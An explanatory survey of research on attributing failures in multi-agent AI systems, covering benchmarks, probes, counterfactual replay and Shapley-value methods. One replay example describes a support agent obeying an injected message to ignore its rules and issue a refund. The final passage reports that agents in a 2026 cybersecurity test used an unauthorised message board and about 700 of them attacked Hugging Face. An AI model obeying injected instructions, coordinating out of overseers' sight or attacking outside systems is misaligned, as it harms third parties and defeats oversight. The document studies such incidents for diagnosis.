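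AgenTracer scored 26.6% on Who&When in these tests, but the figures Liao and colleagues report for it work out to 32% across the same 184 logs. A method's score on the same benchmark can therefore vary between papers.

A weak tracer can still help a stronger model. When Jiang and colleagues gave ASCon's predictions to the large language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%.

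### Comparing repeated runs

FAMAS compares many runs of the same task using spectrum analysis, a technique developed to find bugs in ordinary software. Programmers run a program many times and suspect the parts that are active mostly when it fails.

Suppose 6 out of 10 runs fail. A browsing agent uses a certain search query in 5 of the failed runs and 1 of the successful ones, while the planner makes the same plan in all 10. One common formula in software testing is

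suspicion = failed runs with the action / √(all failed runs × all runs with the action).

The query scores 5/√(6 × 6) = 0.83 and the plan scores 6/√(6 × 10) = 0.77. The query is therefore more suspicious, even though the plan appeared in every failure.

These scores measure a general tendency, not the cause of one particular failure. Something else must have gone wrong in the failed run where the agent did not use the query, and could have in the other five too. The approach is also expensive. Liao and colleagues left FAMAS out of their comparison because it needs the correct answer to each task, unlike the methods they tested.

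### Looking inside the model

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about the decisive step beyond what the model gives in its answers.

They gave small open models the Who&When logs and recorded the activations at the end of each step. They then trained a probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They chose the weights so that labelled steps score highly, and for a new log they take the step with the highest score as the answer.

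The probe found the right step in 47.6% of short logs for the model Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of prompting the model directly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models encode much more about failures than appears in their answers. They also tried "grafting", which connects the parts of the model that attend most to the labelled step with the parts that produce its answer. Grafting raised Qwen's step accuracy to 30.2%.

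The comparison somewhat favours the probe over direct questioning, because only the probe was trained on labelled logs. It might have learned the experts' labelling habits, or where in a log the labelled step tends to come. Its success shows that the model's activations contain something that predicts the label, but they may not represent what caused the failure.

### Scores in late 2026

Zheng and colleagues also questioned much stronger models directly. The table compares their step accuracy with that of other methods on Who&When.

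| Method and model | Logs tested | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | All | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | All | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | All | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | All | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Direct prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra | About half | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct prompting, Claude Opus 4.8 | About half | 46.0% | 39.3% |
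| Direct prompting, Claude Opus 5 | About half | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The best systems now find the exact step responsible in about half of the short logs and more than a third of the long ones, a large improvement since 2025. Asking a strong model a simple question works about as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o.

We can't tell from the table which system is best. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If those were the sizes, Opus 4.8 got 11 long logs right, and Opus 5 and Terra each got 10. With so few logs, Opus 4.8's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. Zheng and colleagues' long logs may also have been easier, since they averaged 29 steps, compared with 52 in the full set that Wang and colleagues used. Finally, Wang and colleagues' method uses the correct answer to each question, while Liao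 and colleagues' method does not.

Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs, and Liao and colleagues' method did so in 74%. But the browsing agent was most often responsible in these logs, so a system could do fairly well by always naming it.

Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a step accuracy of 90.9% on Who&When Pro, a collection of planted failures, but only 27.1% on natural failures from a benchmark called TraceElephant. They trained their method separately for each benchmark and had far more logs to learn from for Who&When Pro. The logs with planted failures were also shorter, averaging about 6 possible steps instead of 27.

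### What the agents were told

The Who&When logs record what agents wrote, but not the instructions and information they were given. If an agent searches for the wrong year, the log may not show whether it misread its instructions or the instructions were wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from these logs. The labels for those failures may be partly guesswork, so even a perfect method might not match them all.

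Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to fix this. It contains 220 failures from three systems, with each agent's instructions, inputs and outputs, and the results from any tools it used. They gave a language model either the full records or only the outputs, and let it search through them:

| Information available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | 66% | 30% |
| Without general information about the system | 57% | 23% |
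| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The inputs mattered most for finding the responsible step. Letting the model re-run the system to test its hypotheses raised step accuracy only a little further, to 33%. Anyone who may later need to investigate a failure should therefore record the inputs at the time, because a better method can't recover unsaved inputs.

Even with full records, experts sometimes disagreed. When they first labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

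### When the failure lies between agents

Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Correcting either agent would have prevented the failure, so both actions are but-for causes. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the agent that invented the fact is responsible because it acted first. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the checker is responsible because the system could still have recovered until the checker let the error through. Both rules are reasonable, but an engineer who saw only one rule's result would miss one of the two places to fix the system.

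Chen and colleagues' rule would also assign blame to M, the silent monitor in the trading case. However, a monitor that does nothing may leave no log entry, in which case a method that selects from logged steps could not identify it.

Some failures can't be fixed by correcting a single step. In one Who&When run, three agents tried to find the character missing from a short program. The right answer was a backtick, but the system answered "k". At step 8, the browsing agent returned incomplete definitions. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking, and at step 12 an assistant made up a solution. Wang and colleagues judge that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not been enough.

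They therefore extend the definition so that, if no single correction would fix the failure, the decisive error is the one whose correction would reduce it most, which here is step 12. This identifies the most useful repair, but the label leaves out the other two agents. The extension also doesn't help when a failure is all or nothing. If A runs as two agents that sell one unit each, trading still halts even if any one of the four sales is corrected, so all four tie.

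The fault may also lie in the system's design. If the designers gave two agents conflicting instructions, the run could fail even if each agent followed its own instructions. Changing one agent's action might have prevented the failure, so that action would count as a decisive error even though the agent did what it was told. The experts who labelled Who&When would still have had to name an agent.

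For such failures, it can be more useful to classify what went wrong than to name one responsible agent. MAST is a taxonomy of the ways multi-agent systems fail, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) discusses it as a basis for testing. An engineer who finds the same coordination problem in many logs can change the agents' instructions or the order in which they work, instead of repeatedly correcting whichever agent acted first.

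Aegis-Bench, which Jiang and colleagues used alongside AgenTracer's logs, allows several faulty agents in each run and distinguishes 14 kinds of failure. ASCon scored 86 out of 100 for identifying the faulty agents, on a measure that penalises both missing a faulty agent and wrongly blaming another. When it also had to identify what each agent had done wrong, its score fell to 32.

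## Testing an attribution by re-running the system

A person or language model reading a log can only estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Engineers who can restart the system partway through can test that estimate with counterfactual replay, which applies an intervention to the real system instead of to a model of it.

### Restoring, changing and continuing

Suppose an agent sends a customer the wrong refund at step 40, and an engineer suspects that it went wrong by not reading the refund policy at step 5. To test this, the engineer would:

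1. Restore the system to its state just before step 5, including its files, its databases and everything the agent had read.
2. Replace the agent's action at step 5 with reading the policy.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end several times, and record how often it succeeds.
4. Restore the same state, repeat the original action, and let the agent continue the same number of times as a control.
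5. Subtract the control's success rate from the success rate with the change.

A single re-run is weak evidence because a language model's outputs are partly random. If the agent has a 20% chance of succeeding from step 5 without any correction, a useless correction will appear to work one time in five. An engineer who tries three useless corrections, once each, has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of seeing at least one "work". Five successes in five re-runs would be much better evidence, since a useless correction would produce that result only 0.03% of the time.

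Agents often recover without help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collected 62 failures that agents usually repeated when restarted before their first irreversible action. When it restarted these runs from random steps without changing anything, the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

Bad luck can also make a good decision look like a mistake. A robot may be right to pick up a cup and still drop it. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) therefore re-runs simulated robots from the same state with the same random disturbances, and keeps a correction only if the robot then gets further with its task.

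Replay can also show how an agent's chances of success changed during a run. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted two coding agents from different points in 107 failed runs and estimated the probability of success from each point. They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake. Models from different families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases, and the newest models also found mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs. Since those runs succeeded anyway, an investigator who has found a mistake still has to show that it mattered.

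### When two steps had to go wrong

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model in which the agent's choices are random. Its software can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit what the agent has read, or swap in another model. The basic test is to redraw one action, meaning that the same agent chooses again from the same state and then continues.

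Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the lookup may prevent the refund, but only because the agent has to make its decision again. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect, which he calls the point of commitment. In this example, it is the decision to refund.

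Redrawing a decision can show its effect only if the agent might choose differently. If the agent would decide to refund every time, redrawing changes nothing, even though the decision caused the refund. An engineer would have to force a different action to discover that the decision was a cause.

The point of commitment can also be misleading when a failure needs two steps to go wrong. Shah tested this with an artificial model in which the total effect of the steps was known to be 0.91. That total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn:

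| Steps kept as they happened | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One of them | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Each step's Shapley value is therefore ½(0.30 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.30) = 0.455. From repeated runs, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for a third step that didn't affect the outcome.

Redrawing one step at a time gives a different result. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the later step reduces it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, more than the total effect of 0.91. An engineer who looked only at the point of commitment, which is the later step, would miss the earlier one.

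These tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is simple and known, but not how well the software would work on long runs by real agents. Shah also uses simulated tools, because re-running an agent with real ones could send a second refund.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis use replay to grade models' diagnoses of failed runs. A model reads a failed run and chooses one step and a replacement action for it. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. They remove or shorten free text in the replacement so that the model can't simply tell the agent what to do next.

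In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but it failed because its email was missing or incomplete. The table shows what happened when different models tried to correct it.

| Correction | Successes after correction | Successes in control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up one order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
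| Step 34: look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: change a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Restarting at step 42 gave the agent another chance to write the email, and in the control, where nobody changed the refund, it often succeeded. Changing the refund was therefore harmful, but without the control it would have looked merely useless.

Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points on average, and Claude Haiku 5.5 raised it the least, by 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's gain rose to 47.4 points when it could reason for longer. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because they contained several independent mistakes.

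Scoring the models by how often they agreed with each other would have produced a different ranking. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the same step as the other models, but it came eighth at repairing failures. Individual diagnoses were also unstable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time, although its average score barely changed.

Other systems use replay to produce diagnoses instead of grading them. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) generates three small corrections for each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. It reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but it re-ran the later steps only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of these repairs. For mathematics, web search and medical questions, it relied on a prediction of what would have happened. The programming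 results also contain an error, because the passes and failures add up to more than the number of tasks.

The programming results show why a high repair rate is not enough to establish a cause. A simpler method, which just had the model criticise and revise its answer, repaired 80% of its failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow. But it made larger changes and did not identify a responsible step.

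CausalFlow tests the steps of a single agent directly. DoVer, which Bonagiri and colleagues describe as designed for teams of agents with a coordinator, forms a hypothesis first. It divides a run at the points where the team made a new plan, uses the log to suggest what went wrong, then edits a plan or message and resumes the run. REFLECT tests a suspected error by adding a repair message to the recorded conversation and running the agent again. It also tries placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step, to help show whether the repair's content and position mattered.

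### Planting the error

Another way to get a reliable label is to plant the error, as AgenTracer's developers did. To build *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and inserted an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept the result only if the run then failed. The resulting 12,326 failed runs cover 26 benchmarks, 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error, and each run is labelled with the agent, the step and the type of error.

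Exact replay matters because regenerating the whole run could change what happened before the error. Even with exact replay, a planted error may not have caused the failure. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time from a certain point, and someone inserts a harmless error there. About 30% of those runs will fail anyway, and investigators will wrongly blame the error. They can rule this out only by also continuing the run several times from the same point without the error.

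Planted failures are also simpler than many natural ones. In a separate collection of 143 agent runs, 81% contained more than one annotated error, and the average was four. A model that can find the only mistake in a run may do much worse when it has to decide which of four mistakes mattered. This may partly explain why Duan and colleagues' method scored much higher on planted failures than on natural ones.

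### Always naming the last step

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows that a method can sometimes score well without reading the log. The agents it studied served simulated airline and retail customers, and success depended on the final contents of a database. For three sets of failures, always naming the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

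Most of these failures were omissions: the agent stopped before finishing, when it could still have succeeded. For example, it might have handed the customer to a human when it could have completed the task itself. No earlier action had made success impossible, so the label marked where the agent stopped trying, usually at or near the end.

To find failures with a more definite decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif looked for the earliest change to the database after which even the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. They found such a change in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks. Among failures with a verified step, always naming the last step as decisive did little better than chance.

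The agents' earlier actions may still have mattered in the other 530 failures. An action could reduce an agent's chance of success from 90% to 5% and still not count, because a perfect agent could have recovered. Shen and colleagues' method would detect such a drop because it measures how the actual agent performs after each step.

To correct for labels that tend to fall in the same place, Naagarajan and Streif calculate a method's gain over position:

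gain = the method's accuracy − the accuracy of the best position rule.

The position rules always pick the first, middle or last step. To avoid choosing a rule that happens to suit the test, researchers can select it on half of the runs and score it on the other half. The table shows some of the results. The two Llama models and Qwen each served airline customers.

| Failures | Best position rule | Best method tested | Gain |
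|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Last, 88% | 53% | −35 points |
| Llama 70B | Last, 67% | 31% | −36 points |
| Qwen 7B | Last, 15% | 32% | +17 points |
| Who&When, short logs | First, 16% | 30% | +14 points |
| Who&When, long logs | Last, 12% | 17% | +5 points |

Position was a much better guide to the Llama failures than to the others, because Llama's failures were mostly omissions. No position rule exceeded 16% on Who&When, although Canale and Soulis cite the 67–96% range as if it applied to existing benchmarks generally.

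None of the gains in the table remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Across the study's 30 comparisons, only six methods clearly beat the position rules, all of them at finding errors in mathematical solutions. But some published systems for agent logs kept a large advantage over the position rules. The best published result on the short Who&When logs was 52%, compared with 16% for the position rule, and on the long logs it was 28%, compared with 12%. By contrast, the original benchmark's best result on one of its two sets was worse than always naming the last step.

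A model may also score low because it defines the decisive step differently from the people who labeled the runs. When Naagarajan and Streif told a Mistral model that the decisive step of an omission was the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy on the Llama 8B failures rose from 41% to 85%. Most of its earlier errors had come from using a different definition rather than from misreading the runs.

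Replay removes the advantage of always naming the last step. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. To score well, the model had to find a step where a correction would work, regardless of where the label usually falls.

### Whether the restored run is the same run

Replay is informative only if the engineer really restores the earlier state. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one, and compared what happened next with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add randomness.

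The restored snapshots were identical to the saved ones, and the program started with the same random seed, the number that determines its sequence of random numbers. But the restored run still differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not record how many random numbers the original run had already used, so the restored run started the sequence from the beginning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the sequence, all 24 restored runs matched the originals.

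Five restored copies of each state matched every time because they all restarted from the same wrong position, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the problem. An engineer has to compare a copy with the original run, or with a separate run that repeats all the earlier steps.

The program retried failed tools until they worked, so the final result was the same in every case. The experiment therefore doesn't show that imperfect restoration leads to wrong attributions. Some attributions also don't need an exact copy of the system. An engineer who wants to know how often an agent succeeds after a change only needs the restored system to produce each possible outcome as often as the original would have.

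Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show that the answer also depends on what the engineer compares. They replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68. When they ignored the printed output, 66 replays matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets, so the gap fell from 26 runs to 4.

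Most of the extra mismatches came from login tokens with different expiry times. A live agent reads the printed output and might react even to differences that seem trivial. The checks can also miss differences. In one case, both ways of restoring a run passed all three checks, but they had stored different login tokens. When Liu and Lu ran the same extra program after each, it could edit a playlist in one restored system but was refused access in the other.

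### A reporting standard for replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history. The investigator should restore a state from the middle of the run and change only the part of the history that the claim is about. For example, they could correct an earlier error, attribute the same message to a different source, replace a passage with neutral text of the same length, or insert an error. The same agent should then continue from that state with and without the change.

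The report should also include a "replay certificate", a measurement of how closely runs restored without changes match the original. It should state whether the claim requires an exact match or only the same outcomes at the same frequencies. If exact replay is impossible, the investigator should run several continuations. A method that uses only logs could still meet the standard if someone had checked its accuracy on a representative set of failures tested by intervention.

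Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing method that reports such a certificate. Causal Agent Replay, DoVer, REFLECT and CausalFlow do not, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiments do not apply the full standard either. Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on another company's servers. When they repeated identical requests to one such model with the same random seed, none of the four responses matched the original, whereas a model on a system they controlled matched all 34 times.

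A certificate also covers only what the investigator checked. Liu and Lu's two restored systems matched until a program used the stored login token. Correcting an agent's history does not undo its past actions. If a false message led the agent to delete a file, removing the message from its history leaves the file missing, and the agent may behave strangely because its history no longer matches its surroundings. To measure the message's full effect, the investigator has to restart the system from a point before the message arrived.

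### A repair is not always a cause

Suppose the engineer confirms by replay that the agent would have sent the right refund if it had read the policy at step 5. Correcting the amount at step 40 would also have worked. Canale and Soulis note that their benchmark accepts both repairs, while a benchmark with one labelled cause would accept only one. Both steps are but-for causes, so choosing between them requires a further rule, such as picking the earliest error.

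A repair can also work at a step that was not a but-for cause. In the trading case, trading still halts if C sells nothing, but if C buys 1 unit instead, net sales fall to 2 and there is no halt. This change would prevent the halt in every replay, and a benchmark that rewards repairs would give it a full score. C's sale would still not be a but-for cause, because the repair works only by having C's purchase offset a unit that another agent sold.

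Replay can also miss causes when a harm is overdetermined. If 2 units were enough to cause a halt, an engineer who removed one sale at a time would find no cause, and would have to remove sales in combination to find out what each contributed.

An investigator of causal responsibility has to replace an agent's action with a baseline action chosen in advance. If the investigator could try any replacement that might work, as an engineer looking for a repair can, C could be held responsible for failing to rescue a market that it had no duty to rescue.

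## Attributing failures that arise from many interacting AI agents

Researchers have used language-model agents to reproduce market crashes, rapid inflation and the polarisation of social networks. In these population simulations, a market can crash even though no trader did anything unusual, and the crash may still happen when the simulation is rerun with any one trade changed. To explain such events, researchers have to divide responsibility for the harm among many small contributions.

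### Treating every action as a player

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value for this, but their players are individual actions instead of agents. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the simulation until a measure of risk passes a threshold that experts have set. This is the extreme event.
2. List every action that every agent took. Ten agents over 34 rounds take 340 actions.
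3. To value a coalition of actions, run the simulation again, repeating those actions exactly and replacing all the others with a safe action chosen by experts. The coalition's value is the final risk minus the final risk when every action is safe.
4. Average what each action adds over many random orders.
5. Add up the scores by round, by agent or by type of behaviour.

They tried this in three settings:

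| Setting | Agents | What each agent decides | Risk | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent | 10 | Whether to work and how much to consume | Unpredictable inflation | Work, and consume at a fixed rate of 80% |
| TwinMarket | 10 | Whether to buy, sell or hold each of ten industry indices | Unpredictable market returns | Hold |
| SocialNetwork | 20 | Whether to post, and whether to like or dislike other posts | Variance of the agents' beliefs | Do nothing |

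The risk measure in EconAgent predicts that inflation will be the same as in the previous round and counts the errors as risk. If inflation stayed at 50%, the measured risk would eventually fall to almost nothing, so the scores explain unstable inflation rather than high inflation.

A run with 340 actions has 2³⁴⁰ coalitions, too many to score exactly, so Tang and colleagues sample 1,000 random orders of the actions. They checked the sampling on small runs of EconAgent and TwinMarket with 4 agents and 5 rounds. These runs have only 20 actions and about a million coalitions, few enough to calculate exact scores. The sampled scores typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones, where 1 means proportional. With 10 orders instead of 1,000, the similarity fell as low as 0.66. The close match at 1,000 orders is encouraging, but the full runs had roughly 270 to 410 actions on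 average, and a high overall similarity can hide large errors in the small scores.

The re-runs also leave out the agents' reactions, because every action is either repeated or replaced and no agent makes a new decision. Suppose one trader's sale frightens nine others into selling. In a re-run without the first sale, the nine still sell, so the first trader is blamed only for the direct effect of its sale on the price. Tang and colleagues in effect force the nine to sell, as they do B in the case where B copied C, so their scores can't show who started a panic.

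### How few agents are responsible

Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives an extreme event. They base this on the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores, which is 0 if all the scores are equal and rises as they become more unequal. They tested five language models in each setting, using five runs per model that ended in an extreme event. The models' average coefficients were 0.46 to 0.61 in EconAgent, 0.43 to 0.51 in TwinMarket and 0.33 to 0.40 in SocialNetwork.

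These figures are weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. With ten agents, a coefficient of 0.5 could mean that one agent has 60% of the total and the others share the rest equally, or that five agents have 20% each and the other five have none. In SocialNetwork, the coefficient would be 0.35 if 13 of the 20 agents shared the risk equally and the other seven had none. The calculation also ignores whether an agent raised or lowered the risk. Every run ended in an extreme event, so we can't tell whether risk is less concentrated when nothing goes wrong.

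The scores may be more useful for deciding what to investigate. In one TwinMarket run, a high-risk agent had instructions to invest for the short term, while a low-risk agent had instructions to invest for the long term. An engineer could change those instructions and see whether crashes become rarer.

Adding up the scores by round shows when the risk built up. In EconAgent, the actions that accounted for 90% of the threshold were complete with, on average, 46% to 79% of the run remaining. In SocialNetwork, less than 2% of the run remained, so a warning based on these scores would have come too late to help.

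Tang and colleagues tested their scores by replacing the highest-scoring actions with safe ones. With GPT-4o mini in TwinMarket, replacing the top ten reduced the risk by 60%, while replacing ten random actions reduced it by 1%. But with Qwen-Plus in EconAgent, replacing the top three increased the risk by 32%. A Shapley value averages an action's effect over all coalitions, so an action can have a high score even if replacing it in the actual run would increase the risk. A change meant to prevent future crashes should therefore be tested directly.

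### What counts as safe

An agent that only takes the safe action gets a score of zero. In TwinMarket, a trader who holds throughout a crash therefore gets no blame, even if buying would have stopped the fall. In EconAgent, an agent that always works and consumes 80% gets no blame either. If the experts had chosen a safe rate of 50%, the same behavior could have received a large score.

Each setting has one predefined safe action, so the finding about concentration depends on that choice. Holding is a sensible baseline for studying volatility, but using it means that every trade counts as a departure from safety, even trades the rules allowed.

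### Fading in a million accounts

Sampling is slow for large populations. With a million agents, 1,000 random orders would take a billion evaluations. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids this with the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with a continuum of players.

Instead of adding agents one at a time, the method increases all of them together from a baseline to their actual values. At each point, it measures how much the outcome would change if one agent increased slightly, and it adds up these effects along the way. If zᵢ is agent i's actual value, f is the outcome and the baseline is zero, agent i's attribution is

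φᵢ = zᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂zᵢ at τz) dτ,

where τ goes from 0 (nobody has done anything) to 1 (everyone has done what they actually did). This is called a path integral because it adds up effects along a path from the baseline to what happened.

The trading halt shows how this differs from the ordinary Shapley value. The method requires a smooth outcome, so we treat the chance of a halt as rising very steeply around 3 units instead of jumping. As the three agents' sales grow in proportion, A supplies half of each small increase, and B and C supply a quarter each. A's share of responsibility is therefore 1/2, and B's and C's are 1/4 each. Splitting A into two copies doesn't change its total share. But the shares would be the same if the threshold were 2 or 4 units, so they don't reflect how necessary each agent was to the halt.

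On a single computer, the method took about 9 milliseconds for a million accounts, while sampling 1,000 orders took about 15 minutes. The method is fast because it uses a formula to calculate the outcome from data about each agent, without re-running a simulation, but it can't show how the other agents would have reacted if one had behaved differently.

### A panel of 100 and the full population

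The main test used 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky, over 14 days in April 2026. These were accounts on a real platform, not AI agents, and the researchers filtered out likely bots. For each of five topics, they recorded every account's followers, its posts about the topic and the replies those posts received, all on a logarithmic scale. They then attributed four indicators to the accounts:

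- **Linear:** the average of the three figures added together.
- **Heat:** log(1 + the product of the three averages).
- **Variance:** how widely the accounts' combined figures vary.
- **Gini difference:** half the average gap between two accounts' combined figures.

Small simulations often model prominent people, so the researchers also drew panels of 100 accounts from the most visible 5%. For a technology topic called Mythos, the table shows the share of each indicator attributed to the most-followed 10% of accounts.

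| Indicator | Biased panel of 100 | All accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96% | 17% |
| Heat | 48% | 24% |
| Variance | 99% | 52% |
| Gini difference | 99% | 43% |

A panel of prominent accounts predictably exaggerates the role of prominent accounts, and making the panel bigger helped little while the researchers kept drawing from the same pool. On the heat indicator, the top 1% of accounts had 11.3% of the attribution in panels of 100 and 10.7% in panels of 10,000, compared with 3.7% in the full population. Random panels of 100 understated their share, at 0.8%, because they usually contained no more than one or two of these accounts. Random panels of 100,000 came close, at 3.9%.

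The result also depends on the indicator. With all accounts included, the top 10% were responsible for 17% of one indicator and 52% of another. The heat indicator averages each account's shares of total followers, posts and replies, so an account with many followers gets some credit for a discussion it never joined.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. In a test on 10,000 accounts, baselines of zero and the population's average produced almost identical rankings. Using the accounts' first-day figures as the baseline produced a ranking almost unrelated to the other two (rank correlation 0.08), although the top ten accounts were mostly the same. This is a serious limitation, because the first-day baseline seems a natural choice for asking who drove a change.

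### Why rescaling doesn't fix the panel

The paper's Attribution Scaling Bias theorem shows that when the indicator is the average of a separate score for each agent, a single number can correct the shares from a small panel. Multiplying each panel member's share by that number gives its share in the full population. For some other indicators, no such number exists.

The proof uses three agents with values 1, 1 and 2, and an indicator based on the products of each pair. In the full group, their shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. In a panel of only the first and third agents, each has 50%. Converting the full-group shares to the panel shares requires multiplying the first agent's by 5/3 and the third agent's by 5/4, so no single multiplier works for both.

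The paper's abstract says that a rescaling factor exists "exactly when" the indicator is linear, but the theorem shows that rescaling can fail for some nonlinear indicators and leaves open whether it fails for all of them. The Bluesky data provide partial evidence on this question. The error after the best possible rescaling was 10% to 30% for heat, about 90% for variance and 97% to 98% for the Gini difference. Even for a linear indicator, calculating the right factor requires the total for the whole population, which someone with only a panel may not have.

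*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* also reports tests on simulated populations containing language-model agents. With 10 and 20 agents, the method ranked the agents much as sampled Shapley values did. The largest of these tests had 1,000 agents, but language models only created some of the characters and messages, and fixed rules did the rest. So there is no direct evidence yet of how the method performs on a million interacting AI agents. In the paper, saying an agent "drove" a phenomenon means only that its share is large, and is not "a claim of counterfactual causation". Someone deciding who caused a harm would need separate evidence of what would have happened without those agents.

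### Valuing coalitions from one recorded run

The messages that agents exchange while working together contain evidence about what each agent contributed. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use this evidence to calculate Shapley values without re-running anything.

The method starts with a rubric that lists the points an answer should contain and gives each a weight. A language model traces each point in the final answer back through the log to the statements that supported it, and records which agent made each connection. A coalition's value is the total weight of the points that its members' connections alone can support.

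In one of their examples, B supplies the key evidence, C rewrites it, and E writes the answer using B's original version. E uses nothing from A or D. B and E together are enough to support the answer, so they each get half the responsibility and the others get none. If another agent had supplied the same evidence and E had used both copies, the answer would have required E and at least one supplier. This is the same structure as the trading halt, so E would get 2/3 and each supplier 1/6.

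Jiang and colleagues prove that their values match ordinary Shapley values if the log reveals every relevant contribution, the order of the steps doesn't matter, and no contribution hides another. These conditions fail if a backup agent would have supplied the evidence had B not done so. As with Suzy and Billy, the log then shows that B supplied the evidence, but not what would have happened without B. A re-run without B would show that B was replaceable.

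The test of the method used 50 medical questions, with three agents working on separate parts of each answer. The method's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time and 0.48 for asking a language model to judge the contributions. The method used about 14 language model calls per question, while the exact calculation used 96.

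For apportioning harm, the method's errors are more informative than its average performance because they arose in situations that investigators would routinely face. The method sometimes missed an alternative route to the same point, reversed the sign of rubric items that penalise mistakes, and divided penalties unevenly when several agents had failed together.

A second experiment corrupted each agent's work in four other kinds of workflow. Agents with higher scores usually did more damage when corrupted, but some that contributed little could still ruin the result because of their position in the workflow. An agent's share of the credit for good work is therefore not a reliable measure of how much harm it could cause.

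### Seven hundred agents and one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate the incident for the research nonprofit METR, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

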